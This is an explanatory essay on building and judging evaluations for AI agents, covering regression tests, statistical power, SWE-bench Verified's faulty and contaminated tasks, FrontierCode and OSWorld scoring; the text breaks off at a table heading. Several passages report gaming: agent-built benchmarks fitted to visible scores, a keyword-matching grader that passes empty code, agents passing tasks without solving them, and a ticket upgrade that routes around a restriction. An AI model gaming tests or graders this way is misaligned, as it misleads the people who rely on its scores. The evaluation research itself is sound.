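Capability tasks can also describe abilities that no current model has. Anthropic says it often builds features that work just well enough today, as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. When a new model comes out, the team runs the same tasks to see which bets were right. Anthropic says teams with such suites can adopt a new model in days while competitors without them need weeks of testing, but it gives no measurements. A poor first result isn't conclusive, because the team may have tuned the prompt to the old model's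 behavior.

A pass rate of zero is harder to interpret. Anthropic warns that when the best models fail a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken, as some in public benchmarks have been. But some sound tasks are too hard. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 tasks in the game editor Roblox Studio, with 16 trials per task. Six of the tasks went unsolved in every trial, although human-written solutions passed the checks and the researchers found no mismatch between the checks and the instructions.

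At the other extreme, a suite is saturated when the agent passes every task it can reasonably pass. Developers can still use it to detect regressions, but not to choose between improvements. Even before saturation, a large gain in ability may raise the score only slightly, because the last unsolved tasks are the hardest. Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new evaluation with multi-step tasks, which gave it a clearer picture of the model's progress.

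### From a complaint to a regression test

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a customer's complaint into a failing test. The method, developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services, combines traces with mocks and assertions. A mock replaces a real component, such as the model or a database, and returns a prepared response. An assertion states what should have happened and stops the test if it did not.

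In the shop, a customer might complain that a stranger cancelled her order. A developer looks up the conversation by its identifier and reads the recorded model and tool calls. The developer finds that the agent accepted an order number as proof of identity and called cancel_order without calling verify_identity.

The developer then writes a test that repeats the customer's side of the conversation. A mock supplies the agent's opening replies so every trial reaches the same point, and the real model takes over for the decision that went wrong. She reuses the process check that verify_identity succeeded before cancel_order as the test's assertion. She confirms that the test fails, rewrites the tool's description and runs the test again. When it passes reliably, she tidies the prompt while rerunning the tests, and keeps the new test in the regression suite.

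Kohl and colleagues used this mixture of scripted and real responses to test an agent that assists drivers. Mocks handled the greeting and a diagnosis of the car, and then the real model had to book an appointment for winter tyres. The assertions checked the tool calls but not the wording of the reply, so developers can reuse such a test in another language by translating the driver's messages. One assertion specified the reason for the appointment as "install winter tires", so it could fail an agent that made the right booking but phrased the reason differently.

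Developers must choose carefully what to mock. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tests this on six small constructed incidents, including one in which an agent refunded an amount equal to the order number. When every step was replaced with its recorded result, the test failed on the faulty tool, the repaired tool and a harmless edit, because the new code never ran. When only the model's original request was replayed and the tool actually ran, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the repaired tool and the harmless edit in all six incidents.

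The same reasoning applies to the cancelled order. If the shop blocks unverified cancellations in the tool's code, the test should replay the model's bad request and run the real tool. One run is enough if the tool behaves predictably. If the shop changes the prompt instead, the test must call the real model, because a recorded response would not reflect the new wording. The developer must also run that test several times.

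A test made from one incident protects against little more than that incident. Chawla and Koul introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools, and their tests caught 51. Of the 141 faults they missed, 110 were undetectable by any test built from the same recordings, mostly because the recorded input never reached the altered code or led to the same decision anyway. The other 31 changed details such as a status label. None of the missed faults allowed the recorded unsafe action, but the shop would still need a separate test for a stranger who changes a delivery address.

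Both methods lack evidence from controlled use. Chawla and Koul simulated the model's responses, so they demonstrated the mechanism but showed little about how often it would help. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found the causes of failures faster, but acknowledge that they did not compare development with and without structural tests.

### Tests for when the agent should not act

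Test suites that grow from complaints tend to become one-sided. Anthropic encountered this problem when it added web search to Claude.ai. If developers test only whether an agent searches when it should, they may end up with one that searches for almost everything. The team therefore wrote both tasks that call for a search, such as checking the weather, and tasks the agent should answer from memory, such as saying who founded Apple. Finding a good balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tasks.

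The proportions matter too. In a suite with 40 questions that need a search and 10 that don't, an agent that always searches scores 80%. Developers can avoid this by balancing the two groups or by reporting a separate pass rate for each.

DoorDash, the delivery company, applied the same idea to agents that review code. Its benchmark includes proposed changes with almost no real faults, because a reviewer that often objects to clean code is also failing. For the support agent, each task about an unverified stranger needs a counterpart in which a verified customer cancels without being questioned again. The shop may have to take these counterparts from ordinary conversations, since user feedback is sparse and mostly about severe problems.

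### How much a small suite can detect

Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks are a great start, because early changes to an agent often have large effects. *Eval-driven agent development* (2026), a workshop at Anthropic's developer conference, began with ten tasks and ended by using them as an automatic check before each release.

Whether such a suite is large enough depends on the size of the effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for a comparison of two scores. For 50 independent tasks, one trial per task and a pass rate of about 60% for both versions of the agent:

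standard error of one score = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 points

standard error of the difference = √(6.9² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.8 points

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a difference has to exceed about two standard errors, which is 19 points here. The threshold rises to 30 points with 20 tasks and 43 points with ten. A small suite can therefore show that an agent has started to verify customers after never doing so, but not that a new sentence in the prompt has made the agent slightly better at refunds.

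The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Fifty tasks made from ten complaints, each worded five ways, may carry little more information than ten tasks. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

A developer can learn more from the same tasks by pairing the results, which means comparing the two versions task by task. Suppose the old version passes 30 of 50 tasks and the new one passes 38, with nine tasks changing from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. The unpaired standard error is about nine points, so the 16-point gain could be chance. The paired standard error is only about six points, because the other 40 tasks had the same result under both versions. If the edit had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. With so few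 changed tasks, an exact test like this or a permutation test is safer than relying on the standard error.

Pairing often helps less than in this example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error was usually about as large as that of a single score, which would be seven points for the shop's suite. Pairing removes the noise from differences in task difficulty but not the noise from run to run, which developers can reduce by averaging several trials per task. Wang illustrates the combined effect of pairing and averaging with models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

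| Comparison | Standard error | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged trials | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The first few extra trials bring most of the benefit. Miller considers a case where the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compared with one trial per task, two trials reduce the variance of a single score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More trials can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance between tasks remains.

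In OpenGameEval, the models' 95% intervals all overlapped, but paired comparisons distinguished 34 of the 78 pairs of models, or 15 after correction for multiple comparisons. Turkel and colleagues also found that two models with almost identical averages differed clearly on 17 tasks, with one ahead on eight and the other on nine. Developers should therefore check which tasks changed as well as the total, because an edit can fix several behaviours and break as many others.

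Larger suites still need repeated trials. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. An unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness of its output, did not make the runs identical and lowered one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because the developer would then be measuring a different agent.

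### Experience at Claude Code, Descript and Bolt

The teams in Anthropic's guide started testing at different times. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first developed it quickly using feedback from employees and outside users. The team later added evaluations, first for narrow qualities such as concise answers and correct file edits, then for broader behaviors such as over-engineering. Anthropic says these evaluations helped identify problems and guide improvements.

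Descript, whose agent edits videos, tested whether the agent avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well. At first people graded the results. LLM judges later took over, using criteria from the product team, and people still check the judges periodically. Descript now runs separate suites for quality and for regressions. Bolt already had a widely used agent when it started on evaluation, and it built its evaluation system in three months. The system analyses the code the agent writes without running it, uses browser agents to test the finished apps, and uses LLM judges for qualities such as following instructions.

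These reports, including the account of Qodo, come from practitioners and were collected by a company that sells the underlying models. The company gives no scores from before and after the test suites existed, and no comparison with teams that worked without them. Starting a suite early or late seems workable, but we can't tell from the reports how much the tests contributed.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints to three changes in the product. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product had reproduced the problems.

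One change lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay, and the team judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. The tests had detected the loss in intelligence but could not show how much users would mind it.

The second change contained a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn and became forgetful. The bug passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. More trials of short, uninterrupted tasks would not have exposed it, because it appeared only after a long pause.

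The third was a prompt instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, detecting it with single unpaired runs at a pass rate of 60% would take about 2,000 tasks. Fifty tasks may be enough to start developing an agent, but they are far too few to detect such a small drop in a mature one. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it releases risky changes gradually.

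### Who should write the tests

Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team maintain the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. It encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, because they know what customers expect and a coding agent can do the programming. Users report failures that nobody anticipated, but they rarely explain what went wrong, so someone at the company building the agent has to decide what it should have done.

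Researchers have begun to test whether agents can take over more of this work. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software repairs. Each builder had up to 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a program to grade them. It could see the original scores and traces of seven models, and could test those models to revise its work. The researchers then collected new answers from these seven models and from three the builder had not seen.

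They counted how often the substitute ranked two models in the same order as the original did. Random ordering would match the original about half the time. The columns for new models include every pair with at least one model the builder had not seen.

| Builder | Terminal-Bench: all pairs | Terminal-Bench: new models | SWE-bench: all pairs | SWE-bench: new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
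| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 41.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |

Half of the ten substitutes ordered fewer than 50% of all pairs correctly. The differences between builders are uncertain because each built only one substitute per benchmark and ten models form at most 45 pairs. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench, for example, is a single pair.

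The construction records show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash found nine tasks on which the visible models' scores matched the original order, then added 31 on which those models all tied. This version ordered 90% of the pairs of visible models correctly. DeepSeek's final submission also ordered 90% correctly using saved answers, but only 55% using new answers. GPT-5.4 wrote a grader that checked for keywords and signs of code, so it gave high scores to an empty function surrounded by the right words.

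Claude Opus 4.7 made more sensible revisions. It found that every visible model got full marks on 42 of its first 50 SWE-bench tasks, wrote harder ones, and corrected mistakes in its reference answers. Its agreement on visible pairs rose from 35% to 80% during construction, but was 50% on new answers.

Newer agents do better. In *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), nine agents built tests of coding, office work and reasoning, and the researchers compared the results with those of 14 established benchmarks. The best agent's tests ranked about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the benchmarks. The highest achievable score was 91%, because the benchmarks disagree with one another. But agents do not yet reliably beat people. A random sample of 120 public tasks, drawn according to quotas that people had set, reached 68%, and only four of the eight agent-built suites with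 complete results ranked the same models better.

In both studies, the builders had existing scores to imitate, and the researchers assessed how well the tests ranked whole models. A shop with a new support agent has no such scores and needs to know whether a particular edit helped. Its staff must therefore decide which behaviour is right, even if an agent writes the test code. Before they trust that code, they can check that the grader passes a reference solution and fails a polite reply that contains all the expected words but cancels nothing.

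## Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being a good target

Between August 2024 and February 2026, companies that released coding models routinely reported a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source software, and teams built their agents to raise that score. OpenAI, which had assembled the set, then stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. Engineers had reviewed every task before the benchmark was released, so its history is a good test of whether a benchmark can replace a written description of what an agent should do.

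### How a task works

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request filed with one of 12 Python projects and later resolved by a programmer. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's full repository as it stood before the fix. It can read files, run commands and edit the code.

When the agent finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent must pass every test in both groups. This is outcome-based evaluation, since the grader ignores how the agent found the fault.

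The tests come from the pull request in which the programmer submitted the fix. The programmer wrote them to check that particular solution, so they may not suit a different one. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench (2023) had this problem, and the benchmark also had vague issue descriptions and tests that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500.

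In early 2025 the best models solved 40–52% of these tasks, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About a year later they solved more than 80%. But the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

Even these figures are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher.

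### The argument that a benchmark is a specification

Anthropic says that evaluations can supply "metrics researchers can optimize against". It is a short step from there to treating the benchmark itself as the specification. Developers would then change the agent until the score rises, without consulting any other description of what they want. For SWE-bench Verified, that argument needs four premises:

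1. A patch that does what the issue asks will pass the tests.
2. A patch that passes the tests does what the project needs.
3. An agent that passes these tasks can also solve similar ones it has never seen.
4. A better agent gets a higher score.

If all four premises hold, a team that raises the score has made its agent better at repairing software. The first premise fails if the tests reject correct work, the second if they accept inadequate work, the third if the agent saw the tasks in training, and the fourth if the benchmark is saturated.

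A task that no agent can pass lowers every agent's score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does harm when developers use the benchmark as a target, because they study individual failures and may spend days fixing behaviour that was already correct.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI suspected that faulty tasks caused some of the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

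In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, the agent must make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The human fix happened to introduce a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function gets an import error before any test runs.

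In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. For instance, one pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues, but the task includes the text of only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain further faults. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

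Graders can also be too strict about numbers. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and must reproduce specific results. The benchmark calculates the range of acceptable answers from the variation across three runs of each paper's code. If all three runs give the same number, the range leaves no room for rounding. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…

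Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the benchmark team's standard harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team, reports that running the model in Claude Code, a less restrictive harness, raised its score to 78%. The team then checked the failures by hand, accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth task whose dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

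The harness accounted for 36 of the 53 points, although Anthropic's shorter account puts the grading faults first. But the freer harness lowered the score of the older Claude Opus 4.1 from 51% to 42%. The grading faults were much harder to notice when the team built CORE-Bench and the best agents scored about 20%. They surfaced when a capable agent used valid methods the team had not expected.

A small omission in the task can have the same effect. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which found that a task could ask for a script without specifying its path, while the tests checked for it at a particular path. An agent that saved a working script elsewhere would fail.

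False failures can affect some agents more than others. Anthropic also describes tasks in one of METR's benchmarks where agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that stopped once they reached it. A developer who optimised an agent on such tasks would reward it for disregarding instructions.

The flight booking in τ²-bench that the grader marked as a failure is harder to judge. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later, but the airline did not allow flight changes on such tickets, so the designers expected the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed any customer to change cabin and passengers in the higher cabins to change flights. Its solution was to upgrade the ticket first and then move the flights.

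The customer would pay more but get the flights he wanted, and each step followed the written policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate but says that finding a clever path around a restriction could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The airline, not the model's developer or the benchmark's designers, would have to decide whether to welcome the extra revenue or close the loophole.

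### Tests that accept inadequate work

OpenAI's audit could reveal little about lenient tests, because it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. METR studied patches that had passed the tests. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and decided whether they would merge each one.

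The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned quality problems that the tests were never meant to measure, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. But they also found patches that should have failed by the benchmark's own standard, because they did not fix the issue or broke other code.

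The 68% baseline rests on 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. METR's published averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. If the true baseline were only 55%, dividing the 23% by it would give about 42%, still about 16 points below the test pass rate. The gap also appeared in all three projects.

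METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many style problems. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

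METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues. A difference in samples may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests should be more common among those tasks. METR's older agents probably failed many tasks because their patches were wrong.

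Agents have also passed tasks without solving them, so Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later project history, which contains the human-written fix.

### Tasks seen in training

The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, and developers train models on public code. A model may therefore have been trained on an issue, its fix and the release notes that describe the fix. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

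Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in six months. Remembered details could plausibly account for an increase of that size, but this doesn't prove that they did, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 received the human fix and the tests, and could vary its questions over 15 turns. All three models reproduced specific material from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the issue and the exact new line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the original code.

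GPT-5 could have given away the answer in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score.

Remembering the fix is especially useful when the tests are unfair. If a test requires a function name that the issue never mentions, a skilled agent that has not seen the fix will probably fail, while a weaker one that has seen it may pass. Developers who go by the score could then choose the weaker agent.

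Test material can also reach an agent through its harness. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the agent's file of worked examples contained test tasks. A developer can make the same mistake by pasting a failed task into the prompt as an example. Held-out tests protect against this only if developers keep them out of both the harness and the training data.

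### When scores stop separating agents

Public benchmarks saturate just as private suites do, and saturation can hide large differences between models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the results of seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench. Their scores ranged from 81.5% to 92.8% on version 2.1 and from 7.6% to 57.9% on version 4.

The models' ranking also changed. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, led on the older version with 92.8%, three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On the newer version, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. The new tasks may require somewhat different abilities, but a developer who had only the old scores would have had no reason to expect SWE-2 to trail by 31 points.

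A benchmark with faulty tasks can saturate well below 100%. An agent that solved every task in SWE-bench Verified except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time of OpenAI's announcement. To score higher, an agent would have to meet requirements that the issues do not state, either by luck or from memory.

### Grading what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Its grading method comes from the first version, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They listed criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them.

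The grader combines several kinds of check:

- It runs ordinary tests of the patch's behaviour, along with the project's build and style checks.
- It runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. This is the "red" step of test-driven development, and it exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did.
- It checks that the patch stays within limits on which files and how many lines the agent may change.
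- For complex tasks, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names and structure that the agent chose. An agent that used another name for get_annotation could then still pass.
- An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability and good design.

The score of a patch depends on the blockers first:

score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker

score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all criteria, otherwise

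Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author has to try to get a passing score with a deliberately incomplete solution, then write a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than that of a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere they apply the same figure to misclassifications of both kinds.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code, the agent should find and fix it there too.

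Criteria of this kind nearly have the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, because the task does not state everything the grader checks. In one task from the first version, the agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

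A programmer could infer that requirement from the function's purpose, but nobody could infer the name get_annotation from the Pylint issue. The distinction is reasonable, but borderline cases depend on the maintainer's judgment. Spelling everything out would avoid this problem, but Cognition argues that such a task no longer tests whether an agent can work out what a user wants. Its example is a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 that specifies even where the finished module must be importable.

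Cognition published the following scores, each at the model's best setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
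| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

These scores understate how often the models' patches clear every blocker. A patch that clears them all earns up to 100% and any other patch earns nothing, so a model that scores 45.5% must clear them all at least 45.5% of the time.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth on the company's new benchmark. Cognition had featured the model's FrontierCode 1.1 score prominently when it launched SWE-2 in September. SWE-2 may have suited the older tasks unusually well, or the larger tasks may have exposed a real weakness.

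Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info".

### The cost of correcting a benchmark

Somebody who wants to use a benchmark as a specification can reply that written requirements contain mistakes too, and teams correct them when they find them. Teams can correct benchmark tasks the same way and give the suite a new version number. They can loosen a test that is too strict, add one where a bad patch passed, replace tasks that appeared in models' training data, and write harder tasks when scores bunch together.

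This reply is good practical advice, but anyone who gives it accepts part of the argument. To call a test wrong, they must already have an idea of the right result, whether from the issue, the project's conventions or the customer. The benchmark is then a record of the specification, and its maintainers need another source to correct it from.

Writing and reviewing benchmark tasks also takes a lot of work. The original review for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual assessments, and the later audit took at least 828 more. At 40 hours per task, the first 150 tasks of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Even experienced maintainers start from imperfect material. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged.

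A replacement benchmark may have the same faults. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but after auditing it, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review led by agents found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%.

Before this audit, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score is suspicious because so many tasks were broken. By the agents' count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of the best model's score must have come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it was at least 14.4 points. Lenient tests cannot explain all of this, since the agents found them in 4.1% of tasks, and they were the engineers' most common label on 9.4%. The model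 must have passed other broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

Audits are starting to take less human work because agents can now do much of the reading, though a person still has to decide the disputed cases. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents had flagged. An agent that audited FrontierCode 2.0 found a security flaw in a project's real code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

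Each correction also makes older scores harder to compare. After its February 2026 upgrade, Epoch AI reran key models and removed the earlier results from its default chart. The CORE-Bench team corrected scores less evenly. Its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a hand-checked score for Claude Opus 4.5 (95.5%) but only an automatic one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness (62.2%). Sonnet's score is fairly compared with Opus's automatic score, 77.8%.

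Corrections can also be biased. Developers have a good reason to investigate a failure that lowers their score, but little reason to investigate an undeserved pass. If they repair only the unfair failures, scores will rise even when agents do not improve. To avoid this, a team can review a random sample of passes as well as failures, and rerun the previous version of its agent whenever it corrects the suite.

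## Scoring subgoals as well as final results in computer use

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. The best-known benchmark for them is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *OSWORLD* (2024). It gives the agent a virtual Ubuntu computer and 369 tasks, such as deleting Amazon's cookies from the browser. When the agent stops, one function fetches the relevant part of the final state, such as a saved spreadsheet, and another compares it with what the task requires. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit on those by saying so.

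In the original OSWorld experiments, the best agent solved 12.24% of tasks. The maintainers corrected faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, according to its website, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. By August 2026, the best agent had reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

OSWorld's tasks are short, taking people a median of 112 seconds to complete. An agent can fail in many more places in a longer task, so a developer learns less from a single verdict on the final state. *OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, therefore divides each task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress through them.

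### A task with thirteen subgoals

In one OSWorld-Pro task, the agent must produce a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a written report and a slide presentation. Subgoals 1 to 3 cover the spreadsheet, 4 to 7 the report and 8 to 13 the presentation. Subgoal 1 is to create the spreadsheet with revenue and expense data, and subgoal 9 is to add an agenda slide.

Suppose one agent can't create the spreadsheet and gives up. Another finishes the spreadsheet and the report, creates the presentation, and then gets stuck on the agenda slide. A pass/fail check that requires all three finished files gives both agents zero. If the grader counts subgoals, the first agent scores 0 of 13 and the second scores 8 of 13, or 62%.

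A comparison like this is an argument against all-or-nothing scoring, though Wang and colleagues use it to argue for process-based evaluation. A grader that looked only at the final files would also find the finished spreadsheet and report, and could give credit for them. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's successor to OSWorld, gives partial credit this way. Its grader uses an average of about 27 checkpoints per task and applies them all to the final state.

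The final files don't show whether the agent kept missing the button for a new slide, never looked for it, or spent 50 steps on something else. A developer would respond differently in each case, and needs the trace to tell which one happened.

Scoring by subgoals in a fixed order also has drawbacks. Under OSWorld-Pro's labelling rules, a step can only target the subgoal in progress or the next one on the list. These rules don't allow for an agent that writes most of the report before it opens the spreadsheet, though that would be a reasonable way to work. *OSWORLD 2.0* accepts any order because its grader checks only the end state. OSWorld-Pro also counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it, so an agent might keep the credit after a later step damages the file.

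### Four labels for every step

OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. 117 tasks involve rarely tested applications, 109 require at least four applications, and 79 run on Linux versions and desktops that differ from OSWorld's. Wang and colleagues used language models to generate the tasks and split them into subgoals. People then corrected the subgoal lists and removed tasks with unclear goals or with subgoals that didn't depend on one another.

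Annotators went through recorded trials step by step and answered four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it for the first time?

For example, when the agent opens the folder where the spreadsheet belongs, the step targets subgoal 1, which is feasible, and makes progress without completing it. Each of the 16,816 steps has four labels, for a total of 67,264.

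A reviewer labelled each trace independently before seeing the annotator's work. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

LLM judges then did the same job and were scored against the human labels using macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The most accurate judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

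| Label | Agreement between people (κ) | Human macro-F1 | Judge macro-F1 |
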